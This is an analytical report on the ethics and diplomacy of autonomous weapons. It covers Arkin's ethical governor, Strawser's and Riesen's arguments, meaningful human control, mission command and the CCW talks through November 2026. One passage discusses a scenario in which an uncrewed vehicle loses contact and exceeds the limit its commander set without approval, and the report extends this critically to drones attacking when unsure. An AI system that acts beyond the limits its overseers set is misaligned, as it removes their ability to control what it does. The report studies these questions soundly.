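Arkin and his colleagues designed a piece of software, the ethical governor, to make a robot obey the law of war. The name comes from the device that stops a steam engine running too fast. The governor sits between the software that proposes an attack and the hardware that would carry it out. If the fire-control agent at the town proposed striking a truck, the governor would go through roughly these steps:

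1. It collects what the machine knows about the target, including how certain the recognition software is and what stands nearby.
2. It compares that certainty with a threshold that people set before the mission. If the certainty is too low, the machine holds fire and may move to get a better look.
3. It checks a list of prohibitions that people have derived from the law of war and the mission's rules of engagement, such as a ban on striking near a hospital. One violation blocks the attack.
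4. It looks for an obligation, meaning an instruction from a human commander that requires attacking this kind of target. Without one the machine holds fire, even if the attack would be lawful.
5. It searches the available weapons and firing positions for the combination that would destroy the target with the least harm to its surroundings. If even that would do too much harm for the target's military value, the machine doesn't fire.

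When the governor blocks an attack, it reports to the operator which rule led it to do so. The fourth step partly addresses Heyns's worry that a machine would kill everyone the law allows it to kill, though the machine would still not spare anyone covered by the commander's instruction.

The whole design depends on the first step, in which the robot must recognise targets accurately and correctly estimate how likely it is to be wrong. If the recognition software assigns a 95 per cent probability that a farm truck is a launcher and the threshold is 90, the governor lets the attack go ahead. It can enforce limits on places, times and weapons, but it can't correct a misidentification that passes the threshold. For the last step, somebody must decide in advance how much civilian harm is acceptable to destroy a launcher, and the treaty gives no formula for this. A human commander has to make that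 judgement too, but can make it with the actual street in view.

Arkin is more cautious than many people who cite him. In 2010 he wrote that it was "too early to tell" whether the project would succeed, and he listed distinguishing combatants from noncombatants among the unsolved problems. In a later essay, *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, he called the work "baby-steps", said that his team had tested the prototype in simulation, and supported a moratorium until such weapons meet international standards. He expected them to be used in narrow situations in wars between states, but not soon in counterinsurgency. This makes his use of the survey awkward, because his evidence of human failure comes from troops fighting an insurgency in Iraq, the kind of war for which he thought the machines least ready.

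In a chapter for the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2017), Arkin wrote that ethical software was probably a decade or two away from use in battle. He told the science writer Paul Hyman that researchers who submit such a project get "little or no feedback" from the Pentagon.

Arkin concludes that if machines obey the law better than soldiers do, there may be a moral duty to use them. A simulation can't establish that they would do so in the field. CNAS's *Statement at United Nations CCW Expert Meeting on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016) fairly points out that it makes little sense to base a ban on the technology of the day, since technology improves. But the chance that a later version will be good enough is an equally poor reason to field a weapon now.

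### The duty to protect one's own soldiers

Another argument is based on reducing the risk to soldiers and doesn't require machines to behave better than they do. In 2010 the philosopher Bradley Strawser defended remotely piloted drones with a principle of unnecessary risk, which Olsthoorn quotes. Under this principle, someone who orders another person to achieve a good goal must not expose that person to lethal risk unless the risk helps achieve the goal in a way that no safer means could. The chosen means must also not be unjust or make the world worse. Strawser concludes that an army taking just action must use drones instead of crewed aircraft wherever it can do so without losing significant capability.

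After an American F-15E went down over Iran in April 2026, the operation to rescue its crew of two involved 155 aircraft and hundreds of people, according to CSIS. An uncrewed aircraft would have needed no rescue, whether a person or a computer chose its targets.

Strawser himself doesn't extend the duty to autonomous weapons. He told UConn Today, in *Zeroing in on Drones*, that a morally responsible human agent has to be involved. In *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022), the philosopher Erich Riesen thinks that Strawser can't consistently exclude them. Drone crews in Nevada are safe from enemy fire but can still suffer depression, post-traumatic stress and guilt. Riesen therefore extends the principle to psychological risk and to moral risk, the risk of being to blame for a wrongful death. He requires autonomous weapons only to match the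 average record of remotely operated weapons in obeying the law of war, which is a lower standard than Arkin's.

Riesen argues that autonomous weapons would move blame away from young soldiers and spread it among commanders, companies, regulators and others. He thinks this is an improvement even if the total blame stays the same, just as it is better for a hundred people to feel one unit of pain each than for one person to feel a hundred. He grants that a drone pilot with less responsibility might kill more carelessly, but replies that a machine's behaviour won't change. That is true of the machine, but the officer who releases it and the company that declares it ready may well become less careful if each expects only a small share of the blame.

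The principle also needs a limit, because armies can protect soldiers by endangering civilians. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots’ Killings*, defend autonomous weapons but treat the fair redistribution of risk as the crucial moral question. In NATO's 1999 air campaign over Kosovo, about 500 civilians died and NATO lost nobody, according to Olsthoorn. The military ethicist Martin Cook observed that the bombing would have been more precise if the aircraft had flown lower, at greater risk to their crews. An uncrewed aircraft can fly low without that risk, so both the attackers' soldiers and the civilians below could be safer, provided that the army is willing to lose the aircraft.

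The most common objection is that safer wars are easier to start. In Cato Unbound's *Reply to Wittes and Singh* (2012), David Cortright worries that drones may weaken moral and political restraints on the use of force, though he doesn't object to their keeping troops safe. Riesen replies that the same is true of any technology that makes fighting safer, and that nobody can settle the size of the effect without evidence. He is right about both, but remotely piloted drones already provide some evidence. Olsthoorn notes that states can use them for targeted killings in places such as Pakistan and Yemen, where sending crewed aircraft is not an option. In such cases the alternative to a drone strike may be no strike at all, which would kill fewer civilians. Strawser's principle excludes means that make the world worse, so if safer weapons lead to enough unjust attacks, it no longer requires anyone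 to use them.

### The American paper of 2018

The US government's humanitarian case concerns civilians more than soldiers. The United States' *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018) was a submission to the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty under which states discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva. It lists five ways in which the technology could reduce harm:

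- munitions that destroy or disable themselves when they no longer serve their purpose
- software that helps commanders notice civilians, for instance by searching hours of drone video
- better predictions of what a strike will damage
- automated identification, tracking, selection and engagement of targets
- less need for troops to shoot back at once in self-defence

The paper's best-known example is the Thanh Hoa bridge in Vietnam. American aircraft flew hundreds of sorties against it over seven years before a handful of laser-guided bombs destroyed it. More accurate weapons allow fewer bombs and smaller warheads, and the paper concludes that states should encourage such innovation instead of trying to "stigmatize or ban" it. The United States' *Agenda item 5(d)* (2020) repeats the five benefits, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) still cites the 2018 paper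 as the government's answer to ethical objections.

However, the paper mentions weapons that select their own targets under only two of the five headings. Under self-defence, its example is a gun that shoots down incoming rockets and shells. Under automated targeting, most of its examples are guided weapons. A person chose the Thanh Hoa bridge as a target, and a person chooses what an AMRAAM air-to-air missile should hit before the missile finds it with its own radar. The CBU-105 comes closer to selecting its own targets, since its munitions pick out individual vehicles. The paper gives good reason to fear that a carelessly worded ban would outlaw weapons that spare civilians, but it contains almost no evidence about drones that search a town for people to kill.

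### Lost links and scarce crews

Military planners have more practical reasons for wanting autonomous weapons. Most drones depend on a continuous link to an operator, which CSIS calls their "tether". Jamming, hills, distance or the curve of the Earth can cut the link, and most drones then crash or drift off course. A drone that could finish its mission alone would still be useful where communications fail.

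The risk of losing the link to the operator is a good reason to automate navigation and the final approach. It is a weaker reason to automate the choice of target, because an operator can often choose the target before the link fails and let the software follow it in, as both sides in Ukraine already do. Automated selection matters more when the target has moved out of sight, such as a rocket launcher that fires and then hides. But once the link is lost, nobody can call off the attack, as at Zaporizhzhia.

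The shortage of crews is another argument for automation. CSIS estimates that drones carry out about 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides in Ukraine. Each small attack drone needs three to six people, so a thousand simultaneous attacks would need 3,000 to 6,000. CSIS calls software "the only way out". But only the commander in each crew decides whether to attack, so automating most of the others' work would free most of the crew and still leave the decision with a person. If one commander had too many attacks to consider each properly, though, the approval would mean little.

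### Incoming missiles and people on the ground

Speed is the best military argument for autonomous weapons, but it applies mainly to defence. Pfaff (2020), in *The Ethics of Acquiring Disruptive Technologies*, notes that any delay in firing at a fast-approaching missile can be fatal. Waiting for permission to fire adds such a delay. An incoming missile or mortar shell also has nobody aboard and moves unlike almost any civilian object. A machine that destroys it hasn't chosen a person to kill, so the dignity argument hardly applies.

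Guns that shoot down rockets and mortar shells may even protect the enemy's civilians. The United States argued in its 2018 paper that these guns give troops time for a considered response. Without them, troops may immediately fire back at the launch site, where civilians may live. There is still a risk to aircraft, as the Vincennes showed when it shot down a passenger plane, so the case is stronger for defences against mortar shells than for defences against everything that flies.

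Very little of this applies to attacks on people. A man on foot or a truck leaving town usually moves slowly enough for someone to look at the picture and decide. A launcher preparing to fire is more urgent, but it may still leave minutes to decide, rather than the seconds a missile allows. In his chapter for UNODA, Arkin argues that human decisions will increasingly hold back military machines as they become faster and more complex. That is probably true, but the machines create part of the need for speed. If one army's drones choose targets in seconds, its opponent has a reason to automate too, and each can then use the other's weapons to justify its own. Two such forces might also escalate a clash before any officer understood it.

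### Rivals who will not wait

The argument from rivalry is that this competition is already under way and a state loses by staying out of it. CSIS writes that "Indefinite caution is not a neutral posture", because Russia learns from every engagement in Ukraine and the United States can't match that by deliberating. According to the Congressional Research Service, American officials have said that competitors may compel the United States to develop lethal autonomous weapons. Pfaff likewise thinks the Pentagon has little choice but to proceed with military AI.

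It is unclear how far ahead Russia is, but it can learn from using even an unfinished weapon, so the worry about falling behind is reasonable. That worry is an argument against giving up the technology unilaterally, but not against an agreement that also binds rivals. Arkin doubts that anyone could enforce a ban, and cites Pope Innocent II's ban on the crossbow in 1139.

CSIS's recommendation is narrower than its warning suggests. It urges the United States to start experimenting with autonomy in training and exercises, where it controls the conditions and can learn how the systems fail. An army could follow all of this advice without letting a machine choose whom to kill.

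## The case for allowing autonomous weapons under human control

Some people would let a machine select its own targets if humans keep enough control over where and when it operates and what it can attack. They might accept a gun that shoots down mortar shells over a base, but would reject a drone that roams a city for days in search of fighters. Russia, China and Austria all endorse some form of human control, but they disagree about how much is enough, who decides, and much else concerning these weapons.

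### From "meaningful" to "context-appropriate"

*Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) traces the term "meaningful human control" to a 2013 report by Article 36 on autonomy in British weapons. The group held that humans, rather than computers and their algorithms, should remain in control of the important decisions about lethal force and therefore remain morally responsible for them. By 2014 the term was a central theme of the CCW talks. Meaningful control requires more than having a human in the loop, because few people would say an operator has such control if she presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on.

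The CCW's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE on LAWS), where national delegations discuss these weapons, later used different wording. Its December 2025 working draft, *Rolling text*, calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" to ensure that states use the weapons in compliance with international law.

The new adjective lets the amount of control vary, which is sensible because a ship's gun firing at missiles over open sea needs less supervision than drones hunting trucks near houses. It may also permit control from further away. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, a newsletter on the talks, records that the group's chair asked whether the phrase acknowledged that people could sometimes exercise control before the weapon selects its target.

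The wording shifted again in September 2026. In *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Human Rights Watch asked delegates to attach the word "human" to both "judgment" and "control". The group of experts adopted its final report later that week. When the chair presented it, he spoke of "control and human judgment", according to the United Nations transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Read literally, that would let a computer exercise control as long as a person exercised judgment, which the older phrase ruled out. Perhaps no delegation intends this.

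Some campaigners had expected the change. UNODA lists an event at the same session with "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" in its title, and in November the International Committee of the Red Cross was still using the old term in the title of its *Autonomous weapons* (2026). Human Rights Watch had been more relaxed about the wording in January, when it wrote in its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) that the substance of the control matters more than its name.

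### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), two philosophers at Delft University of Technology, give the fullest account of what human control consists of in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They start from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory that a person is responsible for an act if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is her own. A phobia that keeps someone indoors while a neighbour needs help fails the first test, and brainwashing fails the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a weapon as part of the process by which an officer acts, and adapt both tests to it.

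The first condition, tracking, requires the weapon's behaviour to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances and to the facts that bear on them. If a commander relies on a system to learn whether children are present at a target, the system must detect children who are there and must not report children who aren't. Since their presence is a reason to hold fire, the attack must also change when they appear.

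A good record doesn't prove that a system meets this condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe software that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It classified new pictures correctly, but it relied on the snow in the background of most wolf photographs, so it would have labelled a husky in snow a wolf. The software at the town could have a similar fault if its makers trained it on launchers photographed on dirt tracks. It might identify every launcher correctly for a week and then attack a farm truck that leaves by a dirt track.

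The reasons a weapon responds to need not be its operator's. A drone built not to strike hospitals, even when its operator wants it to, can still be under meaningful human control because it responds to the reasons of the legislators and designers who imposed the rule. An army could also have full control of a weapon and use it for a massacre, so Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven present their conditions for control as necessary but not sufficient for acceptable use.

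Tracing, the second condition, requires that at least one person who designed, deployed or operated the system understood what it could do and that others might rightly blame them for the results. A drunk driver can't control his car when he crashes, but he is responsible because he chose to drink when he knew he would drive. Similarly, a commander who can't intervene in a drone's last seconds may be responsible for what it does then, because she released it knowing this.

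Aircraft collision-avoidance systems are a closer comparison. They steer airliners apart in emergencies that leave no time for discussion, and pilots defer to them by default. Van den Hoven argues that a pilot therefore has a duty to check beforehand that the system will let her do what she ought to do. If she could have checked and didn't, she may be to blame for a collision. If the designers made checking impossible, responsibility shifts back to them.

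"At least one person" is a lenient standard. An engineer may understand the recognition software thoroughly but know nothing about the town, while the commander may know the town well but know the software only from its marketing. Neither can foresee what the drones will do there. For weapons, the condition makes more sense if read more strictly, so that someone who approves the mission must understand both the machine and the place well enough to predict the result.

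### Practical limits

The December draft turns these ideas into measures that a commander could apply. It says that states should restrict four aspects of a mission and keep a means of ending it:

- **Types of target.** The commander might permit attacks on rocket launchers but not on "military vehicles", a category that could include an ambulance with army markings.
- **Area.** She can inspect one stretch of road before the mission, but not every street in the town.
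- **Duration.** A road that is empty at noon may be full of school buses at three.
- **Number of attacks.** After one strike, people may run to help the wounded. A limit of one forces someone to look again before the next.
- **Halting.** Operators should be able to deactivate the weapon in time, or the weapon should be able to destroy or disable itself.

The draft would also bar a weapon from significantly changing its own mission without human intervention, including by learning during the mission. Without that rule, an orchestrator could widen the area or add a type of target whenever that helped it stop more trucks.

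The table applies the two conditions to several possible missions at the town.

| Mission | Tracking | Tracing |
|---|---|---|
| Attack any "threat" anywhere in town, all day, with no limit on attacks and no means of halting | Fails: the machines would have to handle every bus, crowd and surrender alone | Fails: nobody could predict the results |
| Attack one launcher on an empty stretch of road within ten minutes, with thoroughly tested software, a trained commander and a working link | Met | Met |
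| The same, but the software mistakes any truck on a dirt track for a launcher | Fails | Met only if someone understood the fault or could have found it |
| The same as the second mission, but nobody who approved it has trained with the drones or seen the test results | Met | Fails on the stricter reading |
| Attack launchers on every road out for two hours, with a link that may drop | Met only if each drone can notice a bus beside the launcher and break off by itself | Met if the commander knew how the drones behave without a link |

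The second mission passes largely because the commander has already checked the road and found no buses or houses, so the drone doesn't need to weigh them. As the area and duration grow, she can rule out less beforehand and the software has to decide more. The best argument for the middle position is that an army can make up for imperfect software by limiting both. But narrow limits aren't enough if the drone recognises launchers by the road surface, since a farmer may turn onto that road during the ten minutes.

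Besides its proposed ban on weapons that target people, the ICRC wants to limit autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles and warships (*Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts*, 2026). Other objects are military only while someone uses them for a military purpose. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers but returns to ordinary service before the strike. A launcher stays military, so a commander's decision about it goes out of date more slowly. Earlier drafts contained the restriction to objects that are military by nature, but the chair's draft of July 2026 did not.

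The drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia shows why that omission matters. Its mission to a petrol station, as The Insider described it, would have met the December draft's limits on area, type of target and number of attacks. The drone had no antenna, but the draft joins deactivation and self-destruction with "and/or", so a self-destruct mechanism could replace a communications link. The draft would still forbid the attack if the petrol station was a civilian object, but an officer could argue that the army bought fuel there. Restricting targets to objects that are military by nature would rule out that argument.

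### What the control is for

Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, describes "meaningful human control" as an attempt to specify the control needed to avoid responsibility gaps, situations in which nobody is responsible for what a machine does. The philosopher Jovana Davidovic argued in 2023 that people want control for several purposes, often without saying which, and that each purpose calls for different arrangements. These purposes include safety, responsibility, dignity and the stability of institutions, and they conflict in the case of the town.

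If the purpose of human control is safety, the best form of control is the one that prevents the most wrongful deaths. That might be testing the weapon for months and confining it to a short stretch of road. A supervisor who approves each strike would be worth having only if he caught more errors than he introduced, which an army could test in trials.

Responsibility requires a person with authority who knew what she was releasing. She could decide an hour before the attack and still be responsible, even if her involvement made the strike no more accurate. Dignity, as Heyns and Asaro understand it, requires somebody to consider the people who are about to die, and neither a test report nor a map with a boundary on it meets that requirement.

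Institutional stability, which includes Heyns's worry about rulers who no longer need willing soldiers, concerns the army more than the individual attack. Replacing the soldiers' power to refuse would take several people in different posts, each able to refuse, some of them outside the ruler's chain of command. A single well-trained supervisor who answers to the ruler would not be enough.

The tracking and tracing conditions mainly serve safety and responsibility. Someone who accepts the dignity argument can agree that the second mission in the table meets both conditions and still object that nobody considered the launcher's crew as individuals. The ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people partly addresses this objection, but it would still allow the attack because the drone is looking for a vehicle. Supporters of the middle position have to say either that a decision about the launcher is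 also a decision about its crew, as Sparrow's critics say of missiles, or that dignity doesn't require a decision about each person.

### Control in the planning room

The legal scholar Merel Ekelhof argued in 2019 that armed forces spread control over a long planning process, rather than leaving it to one operator at a screen, as many people in the debate assume. Before an air strike, analysts identify the target, lawyers review it, other specialists estimate the damage to its surroundings, and a commander approves the plan. A pilot who then drops a satellite-guided bomb through cloud is in the loop, but he may never see what he hits and has less control than the people who chose the coordinates.

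Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite Mark Roorda, who similarly holds that NATO's existing targeting procedures can preserve meaningful control over autonomous weapons. Asaro and the lawyer Mary Ellen O'Connell disagree and want a person to decide on each attack shortly before it happens.

The disagreement matters less for a bridge than for a truck-mounted launcher. A bridge doesn't move, and planners can study its traffic for weeks, but they can't know whether a bus will stop beside the launcher just before the strike. Ekelhof's description is accurate, and it counts against any rule based only on the final approval. But when targets move among civilians, planning controls the attack only to the extent that limits on area and time keep the plan up to date.

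### Command instead of control

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, would drop the word "control". They argue that control conflicts with autonomy, since an army gains little from a machine that can act alone if a person must constantly supervise it. They also cite the risk of losing communication links and the need for speed.

Their alternative borrows from mission command, a doctrine with Prussian roots that many Western armies say they follow. A superior states the purpose, the limits and the acceptable risk, and subordinates work out how to achieve the purpose. The Pentagon's orchestrator contest has much the same aim for machines. In an earlier paper, from 2023, Devitt used the phrase "meaningful human command" for a slightly different idea, modelled on the instructions patients leave for their future medical care. Commanders would decide in advance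 which actions a machine could take in which situations.

Hepworth and colleagues illustrate their version with a fictional evacuation in which an uncrewed vehicle has to carry an unconscious soldier to a field hospital. The commander picks one of three routes and orders the vehicle to consult her if a change of route would add more than 5 per cent to the journey. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7 per cent. The vehicle sends a request for guidance, but the message doesn't get through, so it takes the detour without her answer. The commander learns of this partway through and approves.

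Hepworth and colleagues count this as a success, and for an ambulance it probably is, but fire control is different. Suppose the commander at the town has said "check with me if you're unsure", and a drone loses its link while unsure about a truck. If it reasons as the ambulance did, it may attack to serve her wider purpose, even though her order to check was meant for exactly this case. Her approval afterwards would not help the driver. A doctrine of command could suit weapons if losing contact always restricted what they may do, but in the evacuation it gave the vehicle more freedom.

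The proposal also departs less from existing definitions of meaningful human control than its name suggests. Hepworth and colleagues define such control as direct oversight by an operator who can intervene, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not require this. A commander who states her reasons and sets firm limits could satisfy both of their conditions without watching a screen. Hepworth and colleagues report that Ekelhof and another researcher, Eklund, found four elements common to existing definitions: trained and informed operators, a real chance to intervene, well-tested and predictable machines, and a system of accountability. The proposal by Hepworth and colleagues relaxes the requirement for a real chance to intervene and keeps the other three.

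### Agreement by vagueness

Critics say, with plenty of evidence, that governments agree on human control only because each can decide what it means. Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* reports that China has consistently said at the talks that autonomous weapons must stay under meaningful human control. Russia's delegate called human control important in September 2026, but added that states should choose its forms and methods for themselves. Just before the final report's adoption, according to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye stated for the record that "control and human judgment" set no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control. A government that shares this view can accept the phrase without changing any of its weapons.

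Defenders can reply that the law of war has always relied on such terms. "Excessive" civilian harm and "feasible" precautions have no exact definition either, yet lawyers use them, and some attacks plainly violate them. Article 36 (2025), in a briefing on an earlier draft, had a further reason for keeping the phrase, because it considered the link between human control and compliance with the law central to the whole text, presumably because lawyers can argue from it. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript from the last week of talks, the British delegate expected legal and technical experts elsewhere to work on what its principles mean.

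This reply is only partly convincing. Lawyers can give the word "excessive" meaning because they can examine what happened in an attack and compare it with other attacks. "Context-appropriate" control is harder to examine, because much of it consists of what a commander understood and what software would have done in circumstances that never arose. The list of limits is far more definite, since an investigator could establish whether a drone had a boundary, a time limit and a way to stop it.

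Even so, the December draft contains no figures, so a state could set a boundary around a whole province and a time limit of a month. Figures that suited both a desert and a town would be hard to find. An agreement could instead require commanders to set the figures before each mission and record them with their reasons. Investigators could then compare the record with what the commander knew about the place, which would make it much harder for a state to claim it had met the standard without setting meaningful limits.

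## What states and campaigners want, and the Geneva talks

Most governments have voted for negotiations on autonomous weapons, and diplomats in Geneva have discussed the subject since 2014, but there is still no agreement. The main obstacle is that the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. In November 2026 they gave themselves two more years to write a document, without settling whether it will be a treaty.

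### The two-tier approach

The most widely supported plan is the two-tier approach, under which states would prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict the others. The ICRC (2026) says in an advocacy paper that it wants to prevent the use of only the most unacceptable autonomous weapons, not ban them all. The restrictions would resemble the limits on targets, area, duration and number of attacks in the December 2025 draft. States disagree much more about what to prohibit.

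The ICRC's proposed ban on weapons that target people would bar states from developing or using any weapon "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or any whose target profile represents people. The quoted wording closely follows the Mine Ban Treaty's definition of an anti-personnel mine. The ban would cover a drone that targets a person on foot, but not one that targets rocket launchers, unless someone used it against people.

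The reasons the ICRC gives are mostly practical and don't depend on dignity. It finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such a weapon would not seriously risk hitting civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also expects police forces to want these weapons, and armed groups to acquire and modify them. A supporter of autonomous weapons could point to a stretch of front line where no civilian has lived for a year. But soldiers surrender there too, and a wounded man can look much like one lying in wait. (Tank crews also surrender, so the worry applies to vehicles as well, though less often.)

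The ICRC would also prohibit weapons whose effects their users can't predict. One example might be a drone that keeps learning during a mission and changes what it classifies as a launcher. A commander who releases such a weapon can hardly meet her existing legal duties. That makes the prohibition easier to accept, but it also lets opponents of a treaty argue that the law already covers the problem.

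Stop Killer Robots also wants a mixture of bans and rules. Its *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) calls for a ban on anti-personnel systems and for rules on meaningful human control over the rest. The campaign complains that the Geneva talks have narrowed to compliance with existing law, and argues that human control over force matters for other reasons too. It wants states to finish negotiating within one year. If consensus fails, it wants willing states to go ahead without the others, and it cares less about the forum than about starting negotiations.

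### From 2013 to the September report

Heyns raised the subject at the Human Rights Council in 2013. The CCW's parties then held expert meetings on it in 2014, 2015 and 2016 before setting up the Group of Governmental Experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, asked states to conclude a treaty by 2026. *Advocating for a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons systems* recounts that 152 states then backed a General Assembly resolution on the subject.

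The CCW's parties chose a slower course that year, telling the experts to formulate "elements of an instrument" by consensus without specifying what kind of instrument it would be. The experts met formally for 30 days over three years under the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, and worked from a draft that he kept revising. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* records that by September 2025, 42 states were ready to negotiate on the basis of that draft. Guterres and Spoljaric repeated their appeal in August 2026. The Brussels Times' *UN and ICRC issue an urgent appeal on autonomous weapons* (2026) quoted them as warning that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line".

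The experts adopted their final report on 4 September 2026. A Japanese news site gives the fullest account of its contents in 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). Its main elements are:

- Armed forces should use the weapons under a responsible human chain of command.
- They should limit each operation, much as in the December draft, and be able to stop or disable the weapons where feasible.
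- They should guard against bias in data and AI models, and against automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output in place of one's own checking.
- People remain responsible for the weapons' use and can't transfer that responsibility to a machine.

"Where feasible" is open to broad interpretation. An army whose enemy jams every radio link could argue that it wasn't feasible to have a means of recalling its drones.

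Getting every state to agree weakened the text. Austria's delegate told a preparatory meeting a week later that the result was well below his country's expectations, according to a United Nations transcript. He complained that the group had deleted important paragraphs and that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. 日本時事新聞 reports the ICRC's objection that the experts mostly restated general principles of the law of war and couldn't agree on prohibitions or restrictions. The ICRC noted that a ban on unpredictable weapons had broad support but was left out of the final text.

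### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The report's definition is broader than its prohibitions might suggest. It covers a weapon and its components if together they can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention. According to another United Nations transcript, the chair said on the last day of the session that he read the definition as depending on what a system can do, and that the group had considered and rejected definitions based on purpose or primary function. On that reading, an army couldn't exempt a drone by describing self-targeting as its backup mode.

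The definition excludes attacks in which people choose the specific target or group of targets and the timing. The chair explained that a "group" means one that people have identified, such as a particular formation. If people specify only a class of targets and the machine works out which objects belong to it, the weapon is autonomous.

On that reading, a CBU-105 released over a column that the crew has identified probably does not meet the definition, just as it does not meet the one in the Pentagon's policy. The team at the town meets it if the commander orders the team to stop "rocket trucks" and lets the software find them. The Zaporizhzhia drone probably meets it too, because it reportedly searched for a type of object at the petrol station, although Russia could argue that the station was the specific target.

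China has proposed a far narrower definition. In a 2018 position paper for the CCW, it listed five basic characteristics of a lethal autonomous weapon:

1. It carries enough of a payload to kill.
2. It acts without human intervention or control throughout the whole task.
3. Nobody can stop it once it has started.
4. It kills regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
5. It learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expect.

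Few armies would want such a weapon, and attacking regardless of the target is already illegal. If a weapon needs all five characteristics to count, the ban would cover almost nothing under development. It would not cover the team at the town, because a supervisor can halt the drones, or the Zaporizhzhia drone, because it did not attack regardless of the target. China could therefore call for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, as it did in 2018, and keep developing weapons that most other states would call autonomous. In 2022 it divided autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" ones, which it would prohibit, and "acceptable" ones that people can suspend at any time. This resembles the two-tier approach, except that the prohibited tier would be nearly empty.

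China joined the consensus on the September report, which contains a broader definition. The concession may not last, because the experts adopted that definition without prejudice to future understandings, and any state can reopen it.

### What the governments proposed

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed the fastest timetable, with 25 days of negotiation in 2027 and a draft protocol (a binding addition to the CCW) by the end of that year. They argued that states should settle their remaining disagreements while negotiating instead of holding more discussions first. On 22 October a coalition of 50 states, including France, Germany and Italy, called for a strict negotiating mandate on these lines. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), which summarises reporting by the *Guardian*, notes that Britain did not join the coalition.

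Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, who chaired the conference committee responsible for the subject, proposed more time for negotiation. His draft mandate of 23 October provided for 15 days of talks in each of two years and a draft protocol in 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

The United States proposed a non-binding document. In a paper of 4 November, summarised by 日本時事新聞, it argued that states could revise such a document as technology and military practice changed, and could apply it without waiting for ratification. It also argued that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. The argument about revision has some force, since a treaty written around the drones of 2026 might become outdated. But the United States doesn't seem to have been in much hurry to use that flexibility, because under its timetable the first version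 would not have been due until the end of 2029.

| Plan | Outcome | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states | Binding protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Peru | Binding protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| United States | Non-binding document | First version by end of 2029, report in 2031 | 10 a year |
| Adopted in November | Document of undecided status | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

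Russia opposed new rules of any kind. Its delegate told the September meeting that existing law fully applies to these weapons, that he saw no convincing argument for preventive restrictions, and that the weapons could reduce harm in war. He also called it counterproductive to discuss the matter in any other forum. According to Bot Mutiny, Israel resisted a timetable for a binding instrument. Türkiye said the experts' work should not become a step towards one.

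Britain and China took less definite positions in September. Britain called the CCW uniquely suited to the subject and wanted a mandate with broad support that preserved the experts' consensus. China favoured developing rules within the CCW and a mandate acceptable to everyone. A government that says this may sincerely want a treaty, but Russia has a veto in the CCW, so waiting for everyone to agree has much the same effect as opposing a treaty.

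India voted against the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023 and has called a binding treaty premature. Neither India nor Ukraine was among the five states that voted against the resolution of October 2026. Ukraine still has good reason to be cautious, because it is testing software that chooses targets, and a protocol would bind only the states that joined it. Russia probably would not join.

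*Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), an AFP report in The New Indian Express, describes the countries that have the technology as reluctant to be constrained. This is true of the United States and Russia, but France and Germany wanted to negotiate despite their large arms industries.

### Counting supporters

On 29 October the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, called on the CCW's parties to "advance to negotiations on an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons systems". The vote was 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, and China abstained.

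The resolution's wording is weaker than the vote suggests. An "instrument" need not be binding, so a state could vote yes and still prefer guidelines. Several other figures are in circulation, and each measures something different.

| States | Source | What they supported |
|---|---|---|
| 163 | First Committee vote, October 2026 | Negotiations on an "instrument" |
| 130 | Stop Killer Robots, August 2026 | A legally binding instrument |
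| 98 | Stop Killer Robots, November 2026 | Negotiating a binding instrument, or openness to doing so |
| More than 70 | Stop Killer Robots, August 2026 | Negotiations based on the experts' draft |
| 50 | Joint statement, October 2026 | A strict negotiating mandate |

Stop Killer Robots published the figure of 98 midway through the November conference, in an announcement titled *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But the legal news service Jurist reports that the count covers states "supporting or open to" negotiating one. A government that is open to negotiating hasn't promised to sign the result, or to accept a ban on weapons that target people. The campaign also classified these positions itself, so the count is weaker evidence of support than a vote would be.

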